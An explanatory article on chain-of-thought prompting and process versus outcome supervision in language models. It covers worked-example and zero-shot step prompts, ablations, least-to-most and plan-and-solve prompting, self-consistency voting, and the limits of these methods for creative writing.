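# Step-by-step reasoning prompts as process supervision, and their limits in creative writing

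## Background: how a language model produces steps, and who checks them

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to write out intermediate steps (the chain of thought) before its final answer. Jason Wei and colleagues proposed the method in 2022, using prompts that included a few solved problems with the working shown. Two related techniques appeared the same year. One replaces the solved problems with the phrase "Let's think step by step". The other, self-consistency, has the model work through the same question many times and takes the most common answer. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022), an early survey of the field, describes sometimes striking gains on arithmetic, symbolic and common-sense problems.

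Some authors count step-by-step reasoning prompts as process supervision, but in machine learning that term usually means feedback on each step of a model's work during training. Whether the two ideas belong together depends on how a model comes to write steps and on who, if anyone, checks them.

### One token at a time

A language model takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the probability of a whole sequence of tokens as a product:

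$$\Pr(x_0,\dots,x_m)=\prod_{i=0}^{m}\Pr(x_i\mid x_0,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. To generate text, the software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text so far, and runs the model again on the result. It repeats this until the model produces an end token or the output reaches a length limit. The words the user typed and the words the model has already produced play the same role, as context for the next token.

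That is why writing down a step can change what the model writes next. In an example from Xiao and Zhu, John is twice as old as Mary, Mary will be 10 in three years, and the question is how old John is now. A model that answers straight away may produce 20, because "twice" and "10" appear close together in the question. If the model first writes that Mary is 7, the 7 becomes part of the input, and the model only has to double it.

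A prompt is the text a user gives the model. It can include a question, instructions, reference material, and worked examples, which are sample inputs paired with the outputs the user wants. If the task is to correct English grammar, a zero-shot prompt describes the task and gives the sentence to fix, such as "She don't like going to the park." A few-shot prompt puts worked examples before that sentence, such as "There is many reasons to celebrate" paired with "There are many reasons to celebrate", and the model continues the pattern.

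Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine its probabilities. Prompting leaves the parameters unchanged, as Huang and Chang point out. A good prompt draws out an ability the model already has, and the effect ends with the conversation.

The model supplies only probabilities, so the software still needs a rule for picking a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. It is quick, and in principle the same prompt gives the same output every time, but the best next token does not always lead to the best complete text, and a greedy search has no way to go back for a better opening. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If $u_y$ is the model's raw score for token $y$ and $T$ is the temperature, then

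$$\Pr(y)=\frac{\exp(u_y/T)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(u_{y'}/T)}$$

If three candidate tokens have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At a temperature of 2 they are closer together, at roughly 51, 31 and 19 percent. At 0.5 the leading token's probability rises to about 87 percent, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Software often discards the least likely tokens before sampling, because a single absurd word can derail everything after it.

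The right setting depends on the task. Xiao and Zhu warn that deterministic methods such as greedy decoding often produce generic or repetitive text in stories and conversation. For an arithmetic problem, it is useless to vary the answer, but varying the steps that lead to it can help. Because of sampling, a model given the same problem twice may write different steps and reach different answers.

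### Feedback on the answer, feedback on the steps

Supervision in the usual sense happens during training. Some training works by imitation. The training algorithm takes examples of good outputs and adjusts the model's parameters to make those outputs more probable. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The model generates its own outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make outputs with high rewards more likely. The reward can come from a person, a second model or a few lines of code that compare two numbers.

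The OpenAI study *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions. Outcome supervision is feedback on the final result, and process supervision is feedback on each intermediate step. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines the difference more formally. Under outcome supervision, the learner sees every step and a verdict on the result, but has no labels for whether each step was valid. Process supervision adds those labels.

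*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a task in ordinary language. It includes a solution, written by one of the models in the study, that shows the difference between them. In the problem, a man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days?

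The model's first step correctly multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. Its second step includes the line "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12, which is the correct answer. Outcome supervision passes the solution because 12 matches the answer key, while process supervision passes the first step and fails the second.

Uesato and colleagues chose this example because it is bad. It came from a model whose reinforcement learning rewarded only correct final answers, so that training would not have discouraged the nonsense about days. Among this model's solutions with the right answer, 19.8 percent contained at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4 percent for a model trained to imitate full solutions written by people. Such imitation also counts as process supervision, because the examples show the model what each step should look like. The two models got the final answer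 wrong about equally often (23.5 and 22.3 percent). The step figures are rough because they depend on whether one rater or both had to object to a step. The first ranges from 7.9 to 31.7 percent and the second from 4.8 to 18.0 percent, so the ranges overlap a good deal.

The multiplication in the faulty step is correct, and only the sentence around it is false. Xiao and Zhu use a similar case to show why checking answers is not enough. Asked to solve 2x + 4 = 10, a model writes that x must be half of 10, which is 5, then subtracts 2 and concludes that x is 3. They call the logic completely flawed, but halving both sides and then subtracting 2 is a valid way to solve the equation. The model's mistake was in how it explained the method. So even in school algebra, whoever labels the steps has to decide what counts as a mistake. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to mark the first step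 that was incorrect or that had to be undone to reach the right solution. Lightman and colleagues also allowed a neutral label, partly for steps that are technically valid but subtly misleading.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 154 had the correct answer, but 24 of those 154 contained a false step. The error undermined the argument for the answer in only 2 of the 24. The rest were errors such as a false start that the model later repaired or a mistaken side remark. Most of these errors would do no harm to someone who only wants the answer.

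When a model is supposed to reason from a particular text, a correct answer doesn't show that its steps were faithful to that text. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied documents, 49.5 percent of the chains of thought with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the correct answer. This can happen when the model ignores the document and uses a memorized fact that happens to be right. A reader who relied on the chain of thought to learn what the document contained would then be misled.

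Outcome supervision remains popular because it is cheap. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an outcome reward is a single number for the whole attempt, and a process reward is a sum over the steps:

$$R_{\text{out}}=\mathbf{1}\{\text{the final answer is correct}\},\qquad R_{\text{proc}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the score for step $t$, given the steps up to that point. The single number is easy to compute wherever an answer key exists, but it is sparse. If a five-step solution goes wrong at the third step, the reward is zero, which doesn't show where the error occurred. Working out which part of a long output earned or lost the reward is the credit assignment problem, and Lightman and colleagues believe process supervision performs well because it makes this problem easier.

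Labeling steps by hand takes a lot of labor. Their training set contains about 800,000 step labels from human workers, covering 75,000 solutions. A process reward model, which is trained to score steps in place of people, can reduce this work, but it also misses flaws. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested four automatic judges, three of them process reward models. They caught 69.5 to 93.8 percent of flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but only 41.6 to 67.8 percent of flawed solutions that ended in a right one, which are the cases step-level checking is meant to catch.

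Since 2024 the leading developers have also trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, and in mathematics and programming the reward commonly depends only on the final result. A model can therefore write pages of reasoning without ever having received feedback on its steps. Uesato and colleagues noted the same about their own much smaller experiment, in which all the models wrote out steps but only some received feedback on them.

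### Tasks with an answer key and tasks without one

Nearly all of this evidence comes from structured tasks, which have a fixed set of possible answers, one or a few of which can be verified as correct. The face-mask problem, for example, comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers, so a program can grade a solution by checking whether the digits of its answer match those of the correct answer.

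Open-ended tasks have many acceptable results and no answer key. Xiao and Zhu's list of sample training data includes both a task with one correct answer and an open-ended one. The first is to find the total price of 5 apples at $1.20 each, and the reference output is $6.00. The second is to write a short story about a boy named Andy, his dog and his friend Jane, and in the reference output they discover a hidden garden. Any other price for the apples is wrong, but a story with a different plot may be better than the reference.

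If the story is 5,000 words long, outcome supervision is still possible, since a reader, or a second model in the reader's place, can grade the finished piece. But the grade is an opinion, and readers will differ. The grade also has to be spread over thousands of token choices, which makes credit assignment far harder than in a two-step solution.

Process supervision is hard to apply to a story for a different reason. The steps in the word problem are easy to tell apart, and an annotator can point to the first bad one, but a step in a story could be a sentence, a scene, or a plot decision that never appears on the page. Steps in a story are also hard to judge, because a detail that seems unnecessary on the second page may be what makes the ending work. Someone has to define what makes a step good before anyone can reward it.

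As a rule of thumb, Uesato and colleagues suggest outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback for other tasks. By that rule, process supervision suits fiction. But they acknowledge, in general terms, that supervising a process takes more human understanding of the task than supervising a result. It is easy to hire people who understand grade-school arithmetic well enough to supervise its steps.

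These early studies did not show that the advantages would extend to other fields. Lightman and colleagues wrote that it was unknown how far their results would hold outside mathematics. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of expert-annotated errors, still treats it as an open question whether process supervision in fields with clear steps and fairly unambiguous mistakes will help find errors in medicine, law, language or biology. Creative writing is further from mathematics than any of these fields, because it lacks a standard like logical validity, which applies even to legal arguments.

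Prompts that elicit steps became well known through problems like the one about the apples. What do they achieve there, and do they supervise a process at all if no one grades the steps? The harder question is whether the approach also works for creative writing. According to an argument associated with *COIG-Writer* (2025), a dataset of 1,665 Chinese texts with their prompts and reconstructed reasoning, creative writing needs more than stepwise inference.

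## Asking for steps, with worked examples and without

Researchers trained language models to write out intermediate steps before discovering that they could simply ask for them. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the scratchpad, the closest forerunner of chain-of-thought prompting, for long addition, polynomials and predicting a computer program's output, all of which language models did badly. The researchers suggested that this was partly because a model can do only a fixed amount of computation before it produces an output, however hard the problem is. Writing out steps first lets it do more.

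For the sum 29 + 57, the training text follows the method taught in school. It adds 9 and 7, writes 6 and carries 1, then adds 2, 5 and the carried 1 and writes 8 with nothing to carry, which gives 86. The text records the carry after each column, so the model can look it up instead of keeping track of it internally. Nye and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to eight digits, then tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. Models trained only on questions and answers failed completely on the longer sums. With a scratchpad, larger models were more accurate on those sums than smaller ones.

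This was process supervision by imitation. Nye and colleagues wrote that a scratchpad gives a model both extra computation and supervision on how to use it. To test the effect of the supervision alone, they took models trained with a scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. The earlier scratchpad training brought these models no significant benefit. It seems that training on the steps helped only when the models also wrote them out while answering.

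The same researchers also tried putting the steps in a prompt, without further training. Four worked polynomial examples raised the accuracy of a model with 137 billion parameters from 8.8 to 20.1 percent. A much smaller model trained on the task reached 31.8 percent without a scratchpad and 50.7 percent with one. At that point, training looked like the better way to get useful steps.

A scratchpad is also more rigid than a chain of thought. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scratchpad as a workspace that stores earlier results for later steps to reuse, whereas in a chain of thought the intermediate values just appear one after another. Someone has to design that workspace for each new task, which Nye and colleagues saw as a drawback.

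### Eight worked examples

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, dropped both the training and the fixed format. They turned the input-output pairs of a few-shot prompt into triples of an input, a chain of thought in everyday language, and an output. A chain of thought differs from most explanations in that it comes before the answer rather than after it.

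In the paper's opening illustration, the problem is to find how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. In the ordinary prompt, the worked example gives only the answer, 11. In the chain-of-thought prompt, it includes the steps that lead to the answer: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11.

After the worked example, the model has to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it started with 23, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. With the ordinary prompt, the model answered 27. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. The model followed the example's way of laying out the work, but it could not have copied the calculation, because the tennis-ball example multiplies and then adds, while the apple problem needs a subtraction.

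For the experiments, the authors wrote eight other examples by hand, about things such as trees, parked cars and lollipops. In one of them, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels for $3 each. The bagels cost 5 × 3 = 15 dollars, so she has 23 − 15 = 8 dollars left. None of the eight takes more than two steps. The authors used the same eight examples for four of the five collections of math problems. The fifth collection, which was multiple choice, had its own four examples.

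The best-known result is on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9 percent of them with ordinary examples in its prompt and 56.9 percent with just eight examples that included chains of thought. The previous best was 55 percent, from a version of GPT-3 trained on such problems and paired with a second model that checked its solutions. The new prompt alone raised the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 15.6 to 46.9 percent and Codex, a model for programming, from 19.7 to 63.1 percent.

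The gains depended heavily on the model and the problem, as these PaLM scores show. SingleOp problems take one operation, and MultiArith problems take several.

| Problems | Parameters (billions) | Ordinary examples (% correct) | Chain-of-thought examples (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| GSM8K | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| GSM8K | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| SingleOp | 540 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
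| MultiArith | 540 | 42.2 | 94.7 |

Small models gained nothing and often got worse. They wrote fluent chains of thought that made no sense, and some never reached an answer. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method only helps at around 100 billion parameters, but their figures don't show a clear threshold there. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score, while LaMDA, an older Google model with 137 billion, only went from 6.5 to 14.3 percent.

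The largest models already solved more than 90 percent of one-step problems, so they had little room to improve. GPT-3's score on these problems fell slightly, from 90.9 to 88.8 percent, while its score on MultiArith rose from 33.8 to 91.7 percent.

Outside arithmetic, results were mixed. Chains of thought raised PaLM's accuracy at judging whether a sentence about sports was plausible from 80.5 to 95.4 percent. But on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life (such as where you put your grapes just before checking out), PaLM gained less than two percentage points and GPT-3 fell from 79.5 to 73.5 percent.

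### Ruling out simpler explanations

A chain of thought contains an equation, makes the output longer, and brings relevant facts into the text. Any one of these alone might have produced the gains. Wei and colleagues tested each possibility with an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see whether the rest still works. The figures below are for LaMDA on GSM8K. For comparison, the model scored 6.5 percent with ordinary examples and 14.3 percent with full chains of thought.

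In the equation-only version, the examples gave an equation and then the answer, with no words in between. This version scored 5.4 percent, though it should have matched the full chain if the words only conveyed the arithmetic. On three easier collections, where most problems take one or two steps, the equation helped, and on two of them it nearly matched the full chain. So the words seem to matter when it is hard to get from the question to the equation.

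LaMDA's failure on one word problem shows the difficulty. Mike plays ping-pong for 40 minutes. He scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25 percent more in the second 20. How many points does he score in total? Prompted for an equation only, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. With a full chain of thought, it calculated that 25 percent more than 4 is 5, then added 4 and 5 to get 9. The equation wrongly takes 25 percent of the minutes instead of the points, but it happens to equal 9 too. If LaMDA had done the arithmetic correctly, checking only the final answer would not have revealed the mistake.

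In the dots version, the model wrote a row of dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation the problem called for. The dots gave the model more computation but carried no information. The score was 6.4 percent, about the same as with ordinary examples. This rules out extra computation alone as the explanation, at least for a model never trained to use dots. The test is imperfect because an equation is shorter than a chain of thought in words, so the dots added less computation than a full chain would.

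The last ablation put the chain of thought after the answer and showed that the steps help only when they come first. The examples contained the same reasoning, so the order should not have mattered if they helped only by activating relevant knowledge in the model. The score was 6.1 percent. The effect was larger on a task that asks for the last letters of the words in a name, joined together ("Amy Brown" gives "yn"). LaMDA got 77.5 percent right when it wrote its steps first and none right when it wrote them after the answer.

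The exact wording of the examples mattered less. Two other members of the team wrote their own chains of thought for the same eight problems, and LaMDA scored 15.5 and 17.6 percent with theirs. It scored 11.1 percent with a deliberately terse version, and between 12 and 13 percent with examples from GSM8K's training data, written by people with no background in machine learning. All of these scores are well above 6.5 percent.

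Accuracy on other tasks depended more on who wrote the examples. On a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone, the model scored 99.6 percent with one author's examples and 71.4 percent with another's. Two members of the team could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, while a third wrote one that got it to do so perfectly.

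### Were the steps any good?

Wei and colleagues also read 100 of LaMDA's solutions to GSM8K problems, 50 with the right answer and 50 with a wrong one. They judged nearly all of the first 50 sound. The main text reports two that reached the right answer by coincidence, while the appendix reports one. In the appendix's example, a third of 36 sunbathing penguins go for a swim and another third go inside to eat, and the task is to find how many are left. LaMDA worked out that each group has 12 penguins and then gave 12, the right answer, without subtracting anything.

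The standard was fairly generous. In another problem, a grandmother cuts five pies into eight pieces each, 14 pieces remain after lunch, and the task is to find how many the guests took. LaMDA wrote that the guests ate 14 pieces and that 26 were left. It swapped the two numbers, but 26 is the correct answer, and the authors counted the slip as a minor imperfection. Annotators asked to mark the first incorrect step, as in the study by Uesato and colleagues, would probably have failed it. The sample also covers only the problems that LaMDA could solve, about one in seven, presumably the easier ones.

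Of the 50 wrong solutions, 23 were close to correct. Four had only a calculation error, eight used a wrong number in otherwise sound reasoning, and 11 left out one step. The other 27 needed substantial rewriting, mostly because the model had misunderstood the question. In one problem, Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold coins than silver. LaMDA subtracted 30 from 110 and concluded that she has 80 silver coins and 30 gold ones. A chain-of-thought prompt does nothing to catch such a mistake, and the authors warn that the reasoning is not guaranteed to be correct.

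They also point out that lucky answers are rare in GSM8K because the model has to produce a number. A model can much more easily reach the right answer through bad reasoning when the question is multiple-choice or yes-or-no, and they saw this in all their common-sense datasets. So the hand check, though good evidence about arithmetic, is weak evidence about other tasks.

### "Let's think step by step"

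Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that one sentence could replace the worked examples that Wei and colleagues assumed a model needs to produce useful steps. Kojima and colleagues use two prompts for each question.

In one test problem, Megan gets 11 pieces of candy from neighbors and 5 from her older sister, and the question is how long the candy will last if she eats 8 a day. The first prompt contains this problem followed by the beginning of an answer, "Let's think step by step." The model continued from there, writing that Megan has 16 pieces in total, 8 for the first day and 8 for the second. When asked for the answer directly, the same model answered 3 days.

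The second prompt gets the answer in a form that a program can grade. It repeats everything so far, including the model's reasoning, and adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence with 2. For multiple-choice questions, the added words are "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". A script then picks out the first number or letter, so a reply of "probably 375 and 376" would count as 375. Worked examples make the second prompt unnecessary, because every example ends with a phrase like "The answer is 11" and the model ends its reply the same way.

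The main experiments used a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002. These are its results without any steps, with the added sentence, and with eight worked examples that include chains of thought:

| Problems | Zero-shot, no steps (%) | "Let's think step by step" (%) | Eight chain-of-thought examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 | 93.0 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 | 48.7 |

Eight examples with answers but no steps gave only 33.8 percent on MultiArith and 15.6 percent on GSM8K. One sentence that works for any question did much better than these examples, though not as well as examples that included the steps. PaLM showed a similar rise on GSM8K, from 12.5 to 43.0 percent. Small models did not benefit, as in the experiments with worked examples. Both teams used a single chain of thought for each question rather than a vote over many, and all the figures come from 2022 models,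 which predate today's reasoning models.

Some of the other gains in the paper are less reliable, because the score without steps depends on how the second prompt asks for the answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, accuracy rose from 12.7 to 54.8 percent with the added sentence. Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so a score of 12.7 percent suggests that the model was not giving usable answers. When Kojima and colleagues asked for the answer with just "The answer is", accuracy was 54.3 percent without steps and 52.3 percent with them, so the gain disappeared. The results for MultiArith and GSM8K barely changed.

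Adding the sentence lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8 to 64.6 percent, and from 72.6 to 64.0 percent with the plainer wording. Kojima and colleagues read some of the failures and found that the reasoning was often sensible. One question was where a well-used toy car is likely to be, and the options included "child's room", "own home" and "house". The model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room and that a child's room is usually in a house, so it chose "house", but the answer key has "child's room". On another question, about what is necessary for getting in shape, the model chose three of the five options when only one was allowed.

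The authors take this as a sign that the sentence improved the model's common-sense reasoning in ways the score does not capture. They may be right, but they did not count how many of the lost points came from defensible answers, and GPT-3's score on these questions had also fallen with worked examples. The failures do show that some of the questions have more than one defensible answer, though the answer key accepts only one. The model has to pick the most fitting option, and further steps can lead it away from an obvious choice that was correct.

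Similarly, in arithmetic, the model sometimes reached the right answer, then kept adding unnecessary steps until it changed the answer to a wrong one. At other times it rephrased the question without starting to solve it.

### Other sentences, including bad ones

Kojima and colleagues compared 16 opening sentences on MultiArith. Nine encouraged reasoning, four were misleading and three were irrelevant to the task. With no added sentence, the model scored 17.7 percent. The table gives a selection.

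| Opening of the answer | Type | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | encourages reasoning | 78.7 |
| First, | encourages reasoning | 77.3 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | encourages reasoning | 70.3 |
| Let's think | encourages reasoning | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | encourages reasoning | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | misleading | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | misleading | 18.7 |
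| By using the fact that the earth is round, | misleading | 9.3 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | irrelevant | 17.5 |
| Abrakadabra! | irrelevant | 15.5 |

All nine encouraging sentences helped a lot, and none of the other seven made any real improvement, so the benefit depends on which words are added before the answer. The model also does not seem to need an instruction to reason, since the single word "First," did almost as well as the famous sentence, presumably because text that begins with "First," usually goes on to list steps.

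The model's replies to the candy problem, whose correct answer is 2 days, show the difference. After "Let's think about this logically", it added 11 and 5 and divided by 8. After "Don't think. Just feel." it wrote only that the candy would last 8 days. When the opening sentence was an instruction to count the letter "a" in the question, it gave a count of 11 and answered that the candy would last 11 days. Asked to think step by step but reach an incorrect answer, it first gave 3 days, then labelled that wrong and gave 4 as the correct answer.

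Two of the irrelevant openings led to answers that were counted as correct. After "Abrakadabra!" the model wrote that the candy would last 2.75 days, and after the remark about the restaurant it wrote 2.2. The second prompt turned both into 2. Kojima and colleagues marked the reasoning as incorrect in their list, but the score depends only on the final number. Even some of the successes in the bottom rows of the table are therefore accidental.

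The comparison covers one model and one set of problems, and the best of the encouraging sentences scored 33 points higher than the worst. The authors left open how to find better sentences automatically.

They also tested worked examples from the wrong task. With chains of thought taken from CommonsenseQA, the model scored 27.0 percent on MultiArith, compared with 88.2 percent with suitable examples. The gap was much smaller on AQuA, a set of algebra problems that are multiple choice, like CommonsenseQA. There the model scored 31.9 percent with the mismatched examples, 39.0 with suitable ones, and 22.4 with no steps or examples. The model seems to take the form of the answer from the examples as much as the method. "Let's think step by step" did better than the mismatched examples in both tests, so a general request for steps is safer than examples from the wrong task.

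### Dividing the problem before solving it

Later variants also tried to control the content of the steps. One weakness they addressed was that chains of thought worked less well on problems longer than the examples. When the examples joined the last letters of two words, PaLM solved nearly all two-word problems but only 63 percent of four-word problems.

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) splits the work into two stages. The model first divides a problem into smaller ones, following examples in the prompt. It then solves these in order, and each new prompt includes the earlier answers. In one task, the model has to join the last letters of the words in a list. For "think, machine, learning", it first solves "think, machine", which gives "ke", and then adds the "g" from "learning". With lists of 12 words, accuracy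 was 74.0 percent, compared with 31.8 percent for an ordinary chain of thought. On SCAN, a test that turns commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, accuracy rose from 16.2 to 99.7 percent.

Word problems gained much less. On GSM8K the score rose from 60.87 to 62.39 percent, with most of the improvement on problems that take at least five steps (39.07 to 45.23), while two-step problems got slightly worse. The difficulty lay in the first stage, dividing the problem. The model could solve almost all the problems it had failed once Zhou and colleagues divided them by hand. A list of words is easy to divide, but finding the right parts of a word problem is most of the work of solving it. Examples of how to divide problems also transfer poorly to other kinds of question, so a prompt that shows how to break up math problems does not help the model answer whether Aristotle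 used a laptop.

*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) kept the zero-shot method but replaced "Let's think step by step" with an instruction to understand the problem, devise a plan and then carry it out step by step. A longer version added instructions to pick out the relevant quantities, calculate intermediate results and pay attention to the arithmetic. With a later version of GPT-3, the original sentence scored 56.4 percent on GSM8K, the shorter new prompt 58.2 and the longer one 59.3. The plan seems to have been the useful part, because a prompt with the instruction to pick out the quantities but none to make a plan scored only 50.5.

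Wang and colleagues sorted the errors on 100 problems to see which mistakes the new prompts prevented. The longer prompt reduced missing steps from 12 to 7 and calculation errors from 7 to 5. The most common error, misunderstanding the question, occurred 27 times with either prompt, even though the longer prompt begins with an instruction to understand the problem.

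## Self-consistency: sampling many chains and voting

The prompts described so far give the model one attempt at a problem, and a single mistake in the chain of thought usually makes the answer wrong. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had the model solve each problem many times and kept the answer it reached most often.

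They reused the prompts that Wei and colleagues had written but replaced greedy decoding with sampling at a moderate temperature (0.5 or 0.7). A script reads the final answer from each output, usually the number after "The answer is", and discards the reasoning. If the answers from $m$ samples are $a_1,\dots,a_m$, the method returns

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}(a_i=a)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(a_i=a)$ is 1 if sample $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for $a$.

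In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled chain, it subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. In another, it worked out that the second stop was at mile 45, then subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Wang and colleagues suggested that correct chains tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while faulty ones are less likely to agree.

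### Why counting is enough

A model can reach the same answer through many chains, so the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is a sum over every possible chain $r$:

$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_r P(r,a\mid q)$$

There are far too many chains to add up all their probabilities, but sampling gives an estimate. A chain with a probability of 2 percent makes up about 2 percent of the samples, so the share of samples that end in $a$ approximates the total probability of all the chains that lead to $a$.

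Greedy decoding follows only one chain. Suppose the most probable chain has a probability of 20 percent and gives the answer 40, while five other chains, at 10 percent each, all give 25. If greedy decoding finds the most probable chain, it answers 40, although the model is two and a half times as likely to reach 25.

Giving more weight to more probable chains did not improve on a plain count when Wang and colleagues tested it with PaLM on GSM8K. Weighting each vote by the geometric mean of its chain's token probabilities gave 74.1 percent, compared with 74.4 for the plain count. The weights were nearly equal because the model assigned similar probabilities to sound and faulty solutions. Sampling also does most of this weighting already, since more probable chains come up more often and so get more votes.

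Weighting by the probability of the whole chain was much worse, at 59.9 percent. This probability is the product of the token probabilities, so it shrinks as the chain gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a chain of 150 tokens gets nearly 200 times less weight than a chain of 100. Averaging the length-adjusted weights for each answer, instead of adding them up, reduced accuracy to 22.1 percent. Averaging removes the vote count, which evidently contains most of the useful information.

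### The results in 2022

Wang and colleagues tested four language models, including two versions of GPT-3, without training any of them. They drew 40 samples per question and averaged the results over ten runs. The table compares greedy decoding with the vote.

| Model | GSM8K, greedy (%) | GSM8K, vote (%) | CommonsenseQA, greedy (%) | CommonsenseQA, vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1 | 7.3 | 51.4 | 55.7 |
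| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1 | 27.7 | 57.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 81.5 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5 | 74.4 | 79.0 | 80.7 |

The greedy scores differ slightly from those of Wei and colleagues. For PaLM, voting added nearly 18 points on GSM8K but less than two on CommonsenseQA. Voting also helped without worked examples, raising PaLM's GSM8K score from 43.0 to 69.2 percent with the prompt "Let's think step by step".

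Voting can't help if the model rarely produces the right answer. UL2 scored zero at joining the last letters of four words, both with greedy decoding and with voting. On coin-flip puzzles, which have two possible answers, its score went from 50.4 percent with greedy decoding to 50.5 percent with voting, about what guessing would give.

The chains also have to vary. When the researchers shuffled the order of the worked examples 40 times and took a vote over the greedy answers, LaMDA reached only 19.2 percent on GSM8K, compared with 27.7 percent for 40 sampled chains. When the model wrote equations without words, voting raised its score only from 5.0 to 6.5 percent, and the researchers note that a short equation leaves less room for variety. *Chain-of-Thought Matters* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern on questions that require combining facts from several documents.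 Accuracy rose faster with additional samples when the model wrote a chain of thought than when it answered directly.

Sampling 40 chains takes about 40 times as much computation as sampling one. Wang and colleagues advise starting with 5 or 10, which capture most of the gain. They also warn that the answer with the most votes can come from faulty reasoning. In one sampled chain, PaLM correctly answered that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but the populations it gave for the two Albanys it compared were not quite right.

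### When voting makes things worse

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60 percent of the time. A vote over five independent samples is right if at least three of them are:

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2+5(0.6)^4(0.4)+(0.6)^5\approx 0.68$$

So voting raises accuracy from 60 to 68 percent. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the same calculation shows that voting lowers accuracy to 32 percent. Both effects grow with more samples. With 41, accuracy is about 90 percent in the first case and 10 percent in the second.

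If there are many possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. If the model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and spreads the rest evenly over twelve wrong answers, then in 40 samples the right answer gets 16 votes on average and each wrong one gets 2. But if a single wrong answer comes up 45 percent of the time, it is more likely to win. The right answer, still at 40 percent, then wins a little over a third of the time with 40 samples and only about 4 percent of the time with 1,000.

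These calculations treat one question at a time. Over a whole test, errors are correlated because all the samples come from the same model and prompt, and a misleading phrase can cause errors in most of them. A model might average 60 percent on a test of two-answer questions. If it has a 60 percent chance on every question, five votes raise its accuracy to 68 percent. If it always gets the same 60 percent of the questions right and the rest wrong, voting changes nothing. If it has an 80 percent chance on half the questions and a 40 percent chance on the other half, five votes raise the average to 63 percent but lower accuracy on the harder half.

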